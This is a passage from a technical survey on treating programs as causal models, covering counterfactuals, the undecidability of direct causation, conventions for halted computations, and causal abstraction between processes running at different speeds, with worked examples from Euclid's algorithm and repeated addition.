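In Icard's simulation models, the program is the causal model, so the model can introduce variables as it runs. Suppose that ten students arrive at an exam without pencils, and there are ten spare pencils. If there are enough pencils for everyone who needs one, each gets one; otherwise, nobody does. All ten students are therefore prepared. Would everyone still have been prepared if five more students had arrived without pencils?

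In Icard's program, N is the number of students, and a loop from 1 to N gives each student variables of their own. If we set N to 15, the loop creates variables for five students who did not exist in the original run. Another variable records whether some mechanism ensures that there are always as many pencils as students. If one does, there would have been 15 pencils, and everyone would have been prepared. If not, there would still have been ten, and nobody would have been prepared. A fixed graph would have to include variables for every possible student from the beginning.

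Tavares and colleagues built OmegaC, a programming language that can answer counterfactual questions. If x = 0 and y = x + 1, for example, a user can ask what y would have been with x = −1, and the answer is 0. Most languages calculate y as soon as they reach its definition and keep only the result, 1, so later changes to x don't affect it. OmegaC stores the definition and calculates y when it needs it. Tavares and colleagues prove that the operation for asking these questions is not just an abbreviation for operations the language already had. In one example, they use a single frame of video from a car accident to estimate whether the driver would have hit the pedestrian at a legal speed.

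Interventions on programs can violate composition, as the story of the three neighbours showed. In their 2019 paper, Ibeling and Icard identify a class of programs for which this doesn't happen. These programs meet four conditions:

- They write each variable at most once.
- Their variables have times, in the sense described above, and no variable influences an earlier one.
- Holding variables at the values they would have had anyway changes nothing.
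- Every variable eventually gets a value under every computable intervention.

Ibeling and Icard prove that each program of this kind is equivalent to a causal model with infinitely many variables and computable mechanisms, and vice versa. To turn a model into a program, we calculate the variables one after another. If a mechanism needs an earlier variable that has no value yet, we calculate that one first. To turn a program into a model, we let the mechanism for each variable X return the value that the program writes in X when we hold all the other variables at the given values.

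Ordinary programs overwrite their variables, so they are not in this class until we unroll them. The infinite unrolled graph is then equivalent, as a causal model, to a program that computes the graph's values step by step.

### Reading a causal graph off code

Icard defines a direct cause with the same test that gave the arrows in the first section's circuit. Here the test is applied to the one free variable's value when the program ends. If a short program has binary variables and always finishes, we can test every combination of their values. But no method gives the right answer for every program.

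Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program of only a few lines can set X2 to 1 if X1 is a counterexample and to 0 otherwise. X1 is then a direct cause of X2 exactly if the conjecture is false, so we would have to settle the conjecture to know whether the program's graph has an arrow from X1 to X2.

Icard's proof generalises this. For any program P, we can write a program that runs P on X1 and stores the result in X2. X1 is a direct cause of X2 if and only if P gives different results for at least two inputs. No method can decide this for every program P, so no method can decide direct causation for every program.

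However, the question is semi-decidable, meaning that a search will eventually find an arrow if there is one. We list all pairs of interventions that differ only in the value of X1, and run the program under each intervention a few steps at a time, so that a run that never ends doesn't block the others. If both runs in a pair finish with different values of X2, there is an arrow. If there is no arrow, the search may go on forever.

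Such a search can list all the arrows of a program's graph, one after another. Icard also states the converse, that any graph whose arrows a program can list is the causal graph of some program. Mathematicians call such graphs computably enumerable. His proof sketch describes a program that looks for the first two variables with non-zero values, searches the list for an arrow between them, and copies the value of one into the other if it finds the arrow.

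This program can have arrows that are not on the list. Suppose the list contains only the arrows from X2 to X1 and from X3 to X2. We start X2 at 1, hold X3 at 2, and hold X1 at either 0 or 1. If X1 is 0, the program finds X2 and X3 and copies X3 into X2, which becomes 2. If X1 is 1, the program finds X1 and X2, tries to copy X2 into X1, which we are holding, and stops with X2 still at 1. X1 therefore affects X2, although the list has no arrow from X1 to X2.

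We can repair the proof with the test that Ibeling and Icard used to detect sustained interventions. The definition of direct cause leaves exactly one variable free, and the new program first uses the test to find that variable. It then goes through the list, looking only for arrows into the free variable. For each one, it reads the variable at the other end. If the value is not 0, the program copies it into the free variable and stops. Otherwise it continues down the list. Every arrow on the list is real, because if we hold the variables the program reads earlier at 0, changing the variable at the arrow's other end from 1 to 2 changes the free variable. No other variable has any effect on the free variable, because its value never influences what the program does.

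The theorem means that causal graphs of programs can have loops and infinitely many arrows into a single variable. The graphs can even be undecidable. For instance, there is a program whose graph has an arrow from X₂ₙ to X₂ₙ₊₁ exactly when the nth program in some numbering stops.

We can draw a cautious graph from the code. In simple code, we draw an arrow from x to y if a line that sets y mentions x, or if x appears in a test that determines whether the program reaches that line. This graph may include unnecessary arrows, as it does for y := x − x, but it never misses a direct influence. We still need a pair of interventions to confirm each arrow we have drawn.

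Icard describes a race in which a tortoise starts at 1 and moves forward by 1 at every step. A hare starts at 0 and at each step has a 1/4 probability of jumping forward by between 1 and 7. The loop tests whether the hare is behind and runs as long as it is. The variables are the tortoise's positions T0, T1, T2, ... and the hare's positions H0, H1, H2, .... Icard describes the causal graph as two infinite chains.

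By his own definition, there are many more arrows, because the test at the start of each round compares the two animals. Suppose we hold every variable except T1 and T3 fixed, with H1 at 5, T2 at 7 and H2 at 5. If we set T1 to 6, the hare is behind at every test before T3 is set, and the program sets T3 to 8. If we set T1 to 2, the hare has already caught up, so the loop ends and T3 keeps its initial value of 0. T1 is therefore a direct cause of T3. Similarly, each animal's position at one step is a direct cause of both animals' positions at every later step.

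## Computations that stop when the data say so

The loop in Icard's race program runs as long as the hare is behind, so the number of positions the program sets depends on how the race goes. Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest whole number that divides two given numbers, a and b, has the same kind of loop. At each step it replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, r), where r is the remainder of a divided by b. It stops when the second number is 0, and the first is then the answer. From (48, 18), it passes through (18, 12) and (12, 6) and stops at (6, 0) after 3 steps, so the answer is 6.

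Let a(t) and b(t) be the two numbers after step t. A pulse on b(1) can make the run longer or shorter.

| b(1) | Pairs from step 1 on | Steps in all | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (no intervention) | (18, 12), (12, 6), (6, 0) | 3 | 6 |
| 11 | (18, 11), (11, 7), (7, 4), (4, 3), (3, 1), (1, 0) | 6 | 1 |
| 9 | (18, 9), (9, 0) | 2 | 9 |
| 0 | (18, 0) | 1 | 18 |
| 30 | (18, 30), (30, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6), (6, 0) | 5 | 6 |

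The original run sets eight variables, a(0) to a(3) and b(0) to b(3). If we change b(1) to 11, the run also sets six variables that were idle in the original. A graph of the original run alone would not include them.

A pulse can't make this program run forever, because the remainder is always smaller than the number we divide by, so the second number falls at every later step. A sustained intervention can, for example if we hold b at 12 throughout. Every division then leaves a remainder of 0, we replace it with 12, and the program repeats (12, 12) forever. There is also no longest run. The pair (5, 3) takes three steps, (8, 5) takes four, and each later pair of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers takes one more than the pair before it.

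A mechanism must return a value for every combination of its parents' values, but a program doesn't specify what happens after it stops. We therefore need a convention for the variables after the last step. Three conventions are common, and they can give different answers to the same causal question.

### Blank values

Geiger and colleagues' model of bubble sort gives unused variables a special value, which works like a blank square on a Turing machine's tape. Each row of the model has infinitely many positions, so a list of three numbers fills the first three and leaves the rest blank.

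For Euclid's algorithm, we can make a(t) and b(t) blank whenever b(t−1) is 0 or either number at step t−1 is blank. The original run is then blank from step 4 onward, and the run with b(1) = 11 is blank from step 7 onward. The graph contains the arrows between the later variables in both runs, and the intervention changes only which variables hold numbers.

In the printed rules for bubble sort, a position becomes blank whenever the comparison there is blank. The last number in a list has no right-hand neighbour, so its comparison is always blank. One pass would turn the list "3, 1, 2" into "1, 2, blank", losing the 3. The last position should take the carried value instead.

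Statements about all the variables also have to allow for those that stand for nothing. In Icard's exam program, a student's variable is 0 if there is no such student, 1 if the student is unprepared and 2 if the student is prepared. "All the students are prepared" then means that no variable is 1. If it meant that every variable is 2, it would always be false, because infinitely many variables are 0.

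Interventions on a blank variable are harder to interpret. Ibeling and Icard give the example of a variable for the position of the 77th aircraft near a radar station, which is undefined if there are fewer than 77. Suppose there are 40 and we set this variable to some position. A program that loops over the first 40 aircraft never reads it, so nothing else changes. To ask what would happen with more aircraft, we have to raise their number, as Icard does with the number of students.

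### A final state that copies itself

In the Turing machine equations of Gladyshev and colleagues (2026), nothing changes once the machine reaches a final state. If we treat Euclid's algorithm the same way, the original run stays at (6, 0) from step 3 onward.

This lets us compare runs of different lengths at the same step. At step 10, a is 6 without the intervention and 1 with b(1) set to 11. The step must be late enough that both runs have finished. At step 4 of the second run, a is 4, which is only an intermediate value, and only b(4) = 3 shows that the run is unfinished.

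The copied values are variables too, so we can intervene on them. If the rule is to copy whenever b is 0, setting b(5) to 4 restarts the algorithm. The pair goes from (6, 4) to (4, 2) and (2, 0), and the answer becomes 2. A program that has left its loop would not restart. To model such a program, we add a state variable that records whether the loop has ended. Setting b(5) to 4 then leaves a at 6.

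The Turing machine equations already have a variable that records whether the computation has ended, the machine's state S. Changing a symbol on the tape after the machine has stopped changes only that symbol, but a pulse that sets S to a non-final state starts the machine again. A model that marks the end only with blank values has the same weakness. If a(5) and b(5) are both blank and we set them to 10 and 4, a second calculation starts within the same run.

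### One variable for the answer

We usually want to know the final answer rather than the value of a at a fixed step such as step 10. We could add a variable Y that equals a(t) at the first step t where b(t) is 0, and is undefined if there is no such step. Y has infinitely many parents, because for every t there is some run in which Y takes its value from a(t). In any run that stops, Y depends on only finitely many of them.

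The computable models in Ibeling and Icard's 2019 paper can't contain Y, although they allow a variable to have infinitely many parents. Each variable must have a whole-number time later than its parents' times. Since b(0) influences b(1), b(1) influences b(2) and so on, their times increase without limit, and no whole number is late enough to be Y's time. Peters and Halpern's weaker condition, which rules out only infinite sequences in which each variable depends on the next, does allow Y.

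A second difficulty is that the mechanism for Y is not computable in general. An algorithm can search for the first step where b is 0, but if there is none, the search never ends. To return "undefined", it would have to detect that the run never stops, which no algorithm can do for every program. We can avoid the problem with one answer variable per step, Y(t), which is the answer if the run has stopped by step t and "not yet" otherwise. Each Y(t) has finitely many parents, and an algorithm can always calculate it.

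Geiger and colleagues read bubble sort's answer where two successive rows agree, since bubble sort has no step at which some number reaches 0. This works in an ordinary run because each row determines the next, so a repeated row keeps repeating. It can fail under intervention. If the first row is 3, 1, 2 and we set the second row to 3, 1, 2 as well, the two rows agree but the list is not sorted, and the next row is 1, 2, 3.

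They also describe a coarser model in which a single variable stands for all the later copies of a list position and takes the value the copies eventually settle on. This convention gives 1, 2, 3 after the same pulse, but it gives no value if the copies never settle.

### The tortoise and the hare

The tortoise in Icard's race starts at 1 and moves 1 place per step, while the hare starts at 0 and has a 1/4 chance per step of jumping 1 to 7 places, all equally likely. Icard reports that the probability that the hare is level or ahead at step 2 (H2 ≥ T2) is about .36. If we set H1 to 1, this probability is about .21.

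We can check the first figure by adding up the possibilities:

- The tortoise is at 2 after step 1, so the race is already over if H1 is at least 2. The probability is 1/4 × 6/7 = 168/784.
- If H1 is 0, which has probability 3/4, the hare needs a jump of at least 3 to reach the tortoise at 3. The probability of both is 3/4 × 1/4 × 5/7 = 105/784.
- If H1 is 1, which has probability 1/28, the hare needs a jump of at least 2. The probability of both is 1/28 × 1/4 × 6/7 = 6/784.

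The total is 279/784, or about .36. But in the first case the program stops at step 1 and never sets H2 or T2. Both keep their initial value of 0, so H2 ≥ T2 is true only because 0 ≥ 0. If we count only races in which the hare catches up at step 2, the probability is 111/784, or about .14.

The second figure doesn't depend on this convention. If H1 is 1, the race always reaches step 2, and the hare needs a jump of at least 2, which has probability 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14, or about .21.

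| Treatment of races that end at step 1 | No intervention | H1 set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| H2 and T2 are 0, so H2 ≥ T2 is true | .36 | .21 |
| H2 and T2 are blank, so H2 ≥ T2 is false | .14 | .21 |

Putting the hare at 1 makes H2 ≥ T2 less likely with zeros and more likely with blanks. The intervention lowers the probability that the race is over by step 2, because it rules out an end at step 1, but it raises the probability that the race ends exactly at step 2. The formula H2 ≥ T2 could refer to either event.

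Copying the final positions forward also gives .36, but zeros and copies don't always give the same result. With zeros, the probability that the hare is strictly ahead at step 2 is 89/784, or about .11, because 0 is not greater than 0. With copies, it is 229/784, or about .29.

Icard also considers a race in which the hare was at 1, 1 and 4 after the first three steps and caught up at step 3. Would it have caught up by step 4 if it had not jumped at step 1? We keep the other random draws, so the hare stays put at step 2 and jumps 3 places at step 3. It is then at 3 and the tortoise is at 4, so the race continues. At step 4 the tortoise reaches 5, so the hare needs a jump of at least 2 to catch up, which again has probability 3/14. This counterfactual run includes positions at step 4 that the actual run never set.

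The race ends with probability 1, but its average length is infinite. The hare's jumps average 4 places and come once in four steps, so both animals advance 1 place per step on average. If the average length were finite, the average gap at the finish would be the same as at the start, when the hare was 1 behind, but the hare is never behind at the finish.

If the tortoise is even slightly faster, there is a positive probability that the hare never catches up, so the probabilities of the possible results add up to less than 1. Icard argues that we should still accept such programs as causal models, since in practice we may be unable to tell them from programs that stop with probability 1. We can approximate the probability of any result from below by running the program for longer and longer and adding up the probabilities of the runs that have finished with that result. Icard states that,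 conversely, for any set of probabilities that we can approximate in this way and that add up to at most 1, there is a program that produces them.

### Causes at a step and causes of stopping

Gladyshev and colleagues (2026) define causes as values at given times whose change would prevent an outcome. If the outcome is also at a given time, such as "the machine is in state h at step 50", we can always decide whether a proposed cause meets this definition. Each variable in their models has finitely many possible values and finitely many parents, so there are finitely many changes to try, and testing each one takes only 50 steps of the machine.

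Whether something caused an outcome becomes undecidable for Turing machines if the outcome is that the machine *eventually* reaches a final state. The first condition for a cause is that the outcome occurs, and checking this would require solving the halting problem, which is to decide for any program whether it ever stops.

The question remains undecidable even after we have seen the machine stop. For any program P, we can build a machine that reads one bit, then stops if the bit is 0 and runs P if it is 1. Suppose we start the machine with the bit at 0, and it stops. The bit being 0 caused the machine to stop eventually if and only if P never stops. If P does stop, we can discover that the bit was not a cause by running P, but no search can confirm in every case that it was one. By contrast, a search can confirm a direct cause between a program's variables, as discussed in the previous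 section, but can't always rule one out.

These questions are decidable in models with finitely many variables that each have finitely many values. If the outside inputs are constant, such a model eventually cycles, so we can run it until a state repeats and check whether the outcome has occurred. For these models, Gladyshev and colleagues (2025) combine pulses with a logic that has operators for "next", "until" and "eventually". They report an efficient procedure for checking statements such as "if b(1) were 11, then eventually b would be 0 and a would be 1".

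*Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (Parreaux, Piribauer and Baier, 2023) uses a different definition of cause that can also be checked efficiently in finite systems. To decide whether visiting certain states caused a run to reach a bad state later, it compares the run with the most similar runs that avoid those states. The visit was a cause if none of these runs reaches the bad state, and the definition involves no interventions.

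In their example, a driver heading north leaves a highway at the second of three exits, drives straight east through a town and meets a traffic jam at the road on the far side. The most similar alternative routes take the first or third exit and then also go straight east, and neither meets the jam. Taking the second exit was therefore a cause of meeting the jam, although some less direct routes from the other exits also lead to it.

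The verdict can depend on how we measure similarity, which matters when runs differ in length. Parreaux and colleagues prove that, for three measures, checking a cause takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. One measure favours runs that agree for longest from the start. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two runs differ, and the Levenshtein distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run into the other. For example, setting b(1) to 30 in Euclid's algorithm only inserts the pairs (18, 30) and (30, 18). The Levenshtein distance from the original run is therefore 2, but the Hamming distance, with final pairs copied forward, is 4, because the insertions delay the later pairs by two steps.

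### Suppositions under which a program never stops

If we hold b at 12 throughout Euclid's algorithm, the algorithm never stops. Ibeling and Icard (2018) define two readings of a claim like "if b were always 12, the answer would be 7", which give different verdicts in this case. On the weak reading, the claim is true if every run that stops with b held at 12 gives 7. On the strong reading, it is true if some run that stops with b held at 12 gives 7.

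No run stops in this case, so the sentence and "if b were always 12, the answer would not be 7" are both true on the weak reading and both false on the strong one. The strong reading implies the weak one if the program makes no random or arbitrary choices, and the weak reading implies the strong one if the program stops under every supposition.

The strong reading requires that there be an answer, so it is closer to what people usually mean by a sentence about one. The weak reading suits guarantees such as "if the input were damaged, the program would not return a wrong result", which still holds if the program never stops. Programmers similarly distinguish partial correctness, which requires any result the program returns to be right, from total correctness, which also requires the program to stop.

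No method can decide for every program whether a strong conditional is true of it, unless the supposition and the consequent contradict each other. But a method can decide whether *some* program makes a given set of conditionals true, and Ibeling and Icard prove that this is no harder than deciding whether a set of propositional formulas is satisfiable. We need to consider only short programs like those they use as counterexamples to composition. These programs detect which variables are held fixed, and they loop forever wherever the conditionals require that there be no result.

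*Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* (Ibeling, 2018) uses the strong reading for programs with random choices and defines a conditional's probability as the chance that the random draws make it true. The probabilities of "the result would be 7" and "the result would be something else" then add up to the probability that the program would stop. Ibeling also considers programs that stop with probability 1 under every intervention on finitely many variables. For example, a program that flips a coin until it gets heads stops with probability 1, although an endless series of tails is possible. Ibeling shows that the logic of programs that always stop also holds for this class, except on a set of random draws with probability 0.

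Whether an intervention on finitely many variables can prevent a program from stopping depends in part on whether the program overwrites its variables. The race gives each step its own variables, so if we fix finitely many positions, both animals still advance at the same average speed after the last fixed one, and the race still ends with probability 1. The usual version of Euclid's algorithm keeps its second number in one variable and overwrites it at every step, so holding that variable at 12 makes the algorithm run forever.

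## Matching a fast process to a slower description

Each step of Euclid's algorithm divides one number by another. A simple processor may divide by repeated subtraction, which takes two subtractions for 48 ÷ 18 but only one for 18 ÷ 12. To say that the processor runs Euclid's algorithm, we treat the algorithm as the high-level model and the processor's unrolled graph as the low-level model. We then need an alignment that lets one high-level step correspond to a varying number of low-level steps.

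### A fixed number of steps

The alignment is easy if every high-level step takes the same number of low-level steps. Suppose the high-level model swaps two values at each step, so A(j+1) = B(j) and B(j+1) = A(j). A processor that copies one value at a time needs a spare register, t, and three steps: t := a, a := b, b := t. We align A(j) with a(3j) and B(j) with b(3j), and ignore the other variables.

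In general, let F be the low-level update, G the high-level update, and π the map from low-level states to high-level ones. If each high-level step takes k low-level steps, we need

π(Fᵏ(s)) = G(π(s))

for every state s, where Fᵏ means k updates in a row. By induction on j, the low-level state after jk steps then translates into the high-level state after j steps. The induction survives a pulse at any multiple of k, because the condition holds for every state, including the one we have just imposed. If the high-level state has several components, each needs its own group of low-level variables, so that we can change one without the others.

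The effect of a pulse depends on when it occurs during the swap. If we set a to 5 at step 0, b is 5 at step 3, as the high-level model predicts. If we set a to 5 at step 1, the swap's result doesn't change, because t already holds a's old value and step 2 overwrites a. The high-level model has only one moment per swap, so it can represent the earlier pulse but not the later one.

Two definitions of constructive abstraction treat the spare register differently. Suppose we set t to 7 at step 1, which puts 7 in b at step 3. Under the definition that Geiger and colleagues give in *Causal Abstraction*, read literally, an intervention on an ignored variable alone translates into no intervention, so the high-level model predicts the ordinary swap and the alignment fails. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider only interventions on whole groups that stand for high-level variables, and under their definition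 the alignment holds. We use theirs because otherwise we could rarely ignore an intermediate step that affects the result.

### A ratio that depends on the data

Now suppose that a device computes (a × b) × c by repeated addition, for whole numbers of at least 1. The high-level model has two steps, P = a × b and Q = P × c. The device has a running total r, the number m that it is adding, the number n of additions left, and a flag f that is 1 during the first product and 2 during the second. It starts with r = 0, m = a, n = b and f = 1, and follows these rules:

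- If n is above 0, add m to r and subtract 1 from n.
- If n is 0 and f is 1, start the second product. Copy r into m, set n to c − 1 and f to 2, and leave r as it is, which counts as the first of the c additions.
- If n is 0 and f is 2, change nothing.

Here are two runs with a = 2 and c = 3.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r, with b = 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
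| Work done | | first | first | first | second | second | second |
| r, with b = 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Work done | | first | second | second | second | none | none |

Step 2 belongs to the first product if b = 3 and to the second if b = 1. In a constructive abstraction, the groups can't overlap and must be the same for every input, so r(2) can't be in P's group for one input and Q's group for the other. So it seems no constructive abstraction can cover both runs.

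This conclusion is too strong. The argument shows that no fixed grouping of the steps can match each variable with exactly the steps that compute it. But the definitions require only that interventions on whole groups have the right effects, so we have to test particular groupings.

Suppose P's group contains all four registers at steps 1 to 3, the base run has inputs (2, 3, 3), and the source run has inputs (5, 1, 4). In the source run P is 5, so the high-level model predicts 5 × 3 = 15 after the swap. The device gives 20 because by step 3 the source run has already started its second product and loaded its own c, which is 4, and the swap copies that value into the base run.

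If P's group contains only the registers at step 1, every swap works, because the device has not yet read c and goes on to complete whichever first product we give it. But r(1) is only 2 in the run with b = 3, so the map to P has to be r + n × m, which gives 2 + 2 × 2 = 6. This satisfies the definition, although the device has done only one of its three additions and the map does the rest of the multiplication.

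We could require the map to read P directly from one register. In both runs m(4) equals P, but if b = 3, setting m(4) to 5 gives 16 instead of 15, because r still contains the old product. If b = 1, it has no effect, because the run is over. The only other copies of r or m that equal P in both runs are later copies of m, which work no better. So the original claim holds for single registers read directly, but not for arbitrary groups and maps.

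### Padding the short runs

We can avoid the problem by making the first product take the same number of steps for every input. If b is at most 3, a modified device can always spend three steps on it, adding 0 once it has done b additions. With b = 1, the total is then 2, 2, 2 during the first product and 2, 4, 6 during the second. P is r(3) for every input, so we can swap that one variable.

Padding requires an upper limit on b, and every run takes as long as the slowest. If b can be a million, even a × 1 takes a million steps. The padded device is also a different device, so we can't conclude from testing it that the original has a variable we can swap at step 3.

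### Counting events instead of steps

We can instead define R1 as the value of r when n first reaches 0, and R2 as its value when n reaches 0 during the second product. R1 is r(3) in one run and r(1) in the other. This isn't a constructive abstraction, because R1 has no fixed group of low-level variables. It can still be an exact transformation, the more general relation in which the map τ may use the whole low-level assignment.

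To set R1 to 5 for every value of b, we have to give every copy of r a new mechanism, because a fixed pulse won't work. If f(t−1) = 1 and n(t−1) = 1, r(t) takes the value 5, and otherwise it follows the old rule. Geiger and colleagues call an operation that makes new mechanisms out of old ones an interventional. They accept a set of interventionals if it behaves like a set of hard interventions. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in any order, and a later intervention on the same variable must replace an earlier one. Our event interventions meet both requirements, because the tests for R1 and R2 never succeed at the same step and don't depend on r.

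One drawback is that a single high-level pulse changes the mechanism at every low-level step. Interventions can also change when an event happens or prevent it. For example, if we hold n at 2 throughout, the first product never ends and R1 has no value. Finally, the high-level model leaves out the timing of events, so we can't use it to find what r was at step 2 or which of two devices finished first.

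### Merging a register's whole history

Suppose we redesign the device so that each product has its own total and counter, p and i for the first and q and j for the second. P's group can then contain every copy of p and i, and Q's group every copy of q and j. P is the value p settles at. We no longer have to assign step 2 to one product, because p(2) is in P's group and q(2) is in Q's group whichever product is in progress. If we transplant the whole history of p and i from the run with inputs (5, 1, 4) into the run with inputs (2, 3, 3), the second product starts after step 1 and adds 5 three times, which gives 15.

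A grouping fixed in advance can cover both inputs, even with a map that does no multiplication. We have to transplant the counter along with the total. If we transplanted only p from a run with b = 5, the second product would start after step 3 and add unfinished totals. This method can't represent pulses on single copies, such as p(2). It also doesn't help with the original device, which uses r for both products, because merging the whole history of r leaves only the final answer.

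Geiger and colleagues show that every alignment combines three operations: marginalisation, which drops variables; variable merge, which combines several variables into one; and value merge, which treats different values as the same. Their bubble sort example uses all three.

Marginalising the infinite acyclic model of bubble sort gives the coarser model described earlier, which keeps only the list at each pass and so can't represent a change to a single comparison. Each pass sets position i to min(xᵢ₊₁, max(x₁, …, xᵢ)) and the last position to the maximum of the list. (The printed formula uses the new value at position i − 1 instead of the running maximum, so it would turn 3, 1, 2 into a list that begins 1, 1.) For example, the list 3, 2, 1 becomes 2, 1, 3 after one pass and 1, 2, 3 after two.

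| Row | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (input) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 and later | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The variable merge turns each column, from row 2 down, into one variable whose value is an infinite sequence. Position 1 becomes the sequence 2, 1, 1, 1, …, and position 2 becomes 1, 2, 2, 2, …. We can still reconstruct the entire run from these values, but we can't change one position at one pass. The histories of positions 1 and 2 also depend on each other, so the model is cyclic and its graph no longer shows the direction of time. It still has only one solution for each input, because every entry in a sequence depends only on entries from the pass before. Geiger and colleagues define a hard intervention as one on finitely many variables, so strictly we can't set an infinite column unless we limit the number of passes.

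The value merge replaces each sequence with the value it settles on, here 1, 2 and 3. This leaves a map from unsorted lists to sorted ones, which omits the number of passes and the intermediate lists. Every correct sorting algorithm has the same map.

The value merge also loses the effects of interventions on the merged variables. In the run for 3, 2, 1, we can replace the history of position 1 with 5, 5, 5, … or with 9, 5, 5, …. Both histories occur in ordinary runs, for the lists 5, 6, 7 and 9, 10, 5, and both settle on 5. With the first, the whole list settles on 5, 5, 5, but with the second it settles on 5, 5, 9, because the 9 moves along the list before the 5 arrives. Setting position 1 to 5 therefore has no single effect on the other positions. The final model correctly predicts only the results of changing the input.

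### Maps between states

Computer scientists who verify programs have long had to match machines that run at different speeds, and they usually match whole states instead of individual variables. A simulation relates states of one machine to states of another so that, whenever the first machine takes a step from a related pair, the second can move so that their new states are also related. A bisimulation requires this in both directions.

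In *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1988; journal version 1991), Abadi and Lamport study the case where the relation is a function. A refinement mapping takes each low-level state to a high-level state and preserves everything visible from outside. Each low-level step becomes either a high-level step or a "stuttering" step, in which the high-level state doesn't change. The mapping must also preserve any requirement that something eventually happens.

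For the original repeated-addition device, we can define the high-level state as the pair (P, Q), with a dash for a value that isn't ready. P equals r when n first reaches 0, and equals m during the second product. Q equals r when n reaches 0 again.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q with b = 3 | –, – | –, – | –, – | 6, – | 6, – | 6, – | 6, 18 |
| P, Q with b = 1 | –, – | 2, – | 2, – | 2, – | 2, 6 | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |

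Both runs go through the same three stages, and the stuttering steps account for the difference in speed. One map therefore works for every value of b, and we don't need to assign step 2 to either product.

A refinement mapping describes how the device runs when nobody interferes, so it doesn't automatically cover interventions. If b = 3 and we set m to 5 at step 4, the map gives P = 5, and the high-level model predicts 15. The device gives 16, as we saw. If we set both r and m to 5, the device gives 15. We can avoid this mismatch by leaving the map undefined for states where r isn't the right multiple of m. A change to the device then counts as setting P to 5 only if it adjusts every register that depends on P.

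The slower description can also have too many steps. Abadi and Lamport give the example of two clocks that display hours and minutes and hide the seconds. One advances by 1 second per step and the other by 10. Rounding the time on the one-second clock down to a multiple of 10 gives a run of the ten-second clock with nine stuttering steps for every real one. No mapping works in the other direction, because the ten-second clock changes its display every six steps and the one-second clock must take 59 hidden steps between changes.

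Abadi and Lamport solve this by adding an auxiliary variable to the ten-second clock, which makes it take extra steps without changing what it displays. Their auxiliary variables are either history variables, which record the past, or prophecy variables, which anticipate choices the machine has not yet made. They prove that, under three technical conditions, these variables are enough to provide a refinement mapping whenever one specification implements the other. In *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, Lamport and Merz (2017) found the original prophecy variables very difficult to use in practice, and they add the extra steps with a separate stuttering variable.

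Auxiliary variables have no effect on the machine, which makes them harmless for verification but useless for interventions. Lamport and Merz describe a server that receives numbers and reports whether each is the largest or smallest so far. One specification stores every number received, and the other stores only the smallest and largest. To map the second to the first, we need a history variable that records the full set. Suppose the server has received 1 and 5, and we add 9 to the recorded set. If 7 arrives next, the specification that stores the full set reports that 7 is neither the largest nor the smallest. The server that stores only two numbers doesn't use the recorded set, so it compares 7 with 5 and reports that 7 is the largest so far.

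The encoding of bounded automata by Gladyshev and colleagues (2026) shows that the correspondence can depend on history even when the two machines run at the same speed. As in their Turing machine equations, the variable that represents a given tape cell changes as the head moves. Their proof maps cell k to the variable numbered k − o, where o is the sum of all the head's moves except the latest. If the head starts at cell 0 and moves right, right and left, o is 2 and cell 3 corresponds to X1. If it instead moves right, stays put and moves left, o is 1 and cell 3 corresponds to X2.

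The proof uses a bisimulation that matches two states only if the same sequence of moves led to both. As in the proof for Turing machines, a match at one step guarantees a match at the next, here with the new value of o. Gladyshev and colleagues note that the position of the left end marker also gives o, so for these automata the current state is enough to determine it. Their method also covers Turing machines without end markers. There, a history variable that adds up the moves would make the relation a function of the state, but an intervention on cell 3 must still change X1 in one run and X2 in another.

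### Why the matching can't be arbitrary

If the matching can depend on the data, we have to restrict how. Consider a device that only counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and never receives a, b or c. Suppose all three are greater than 1, and define the end of the first product as step a × b, when the counter holds exactly a × b. Define the end of the second product as the first later step at which the counter holds c times that number, which is a × b × c. Interventions also have the right effect. If c = 3 and we set the first product to 5, the counter continues from 5, and the second product ends when it reaches 15. Under these definitions, the counter implements the whole calculation, but only because we used a, b and c to define the events.

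The theorem by Sutter and colleagues mentioned earlier leads to the same conclusion for neural networks. With unrestricted recodings, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- For each possible output, every layer has some activation that produces it.
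- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof is roughly that the activations identify the input, so a recoding can assign them the values the algorithm's variables have on that input. The recoding can also map each swapped combination of values to an activation that produces the output the algorithm requires, because every output is reachable.

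The theorem proves that such a recoding exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In the experiments, learning often succeeded anyway, for both trained models and models with random weights. A language model with 410 million parameters began to identify indirect objects only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy at every stage of training. Linear maps came close only for the fully trained model. But for an algorithm that copies the first object in the hierarchical equality task, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the learned maps were too small for this algorithm.

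The theorem covers recodings within the layers of an acyclic network, and Sutter and colleagues leave cyclic models to future work. The theorem doesn't directly cover the choice of time steps, but the counter shows that this choice can cause the same problem. If we allowed arbitrary recodings and arbitrary time steps, a claim that some process implements a slower algorithm would rule out almost nothing.

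Event indexing is still informative if the test for an event is simple, specified in advance, and uses only the device's own state. In the repeated-addition device, the first product ends when n reaches 0, and adding 2 to n during that product delays its end by two steps. The counter fails this requirement because its state contains neither a nor b. A trained network has no register labelled n, so anyone who claims that it spends a variable number of steps on each step of an algorithm should find the internal signal that marks the boundaries between algorithm steps and show that changing the signal moves them.

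## An unrolled description and an unrolled device

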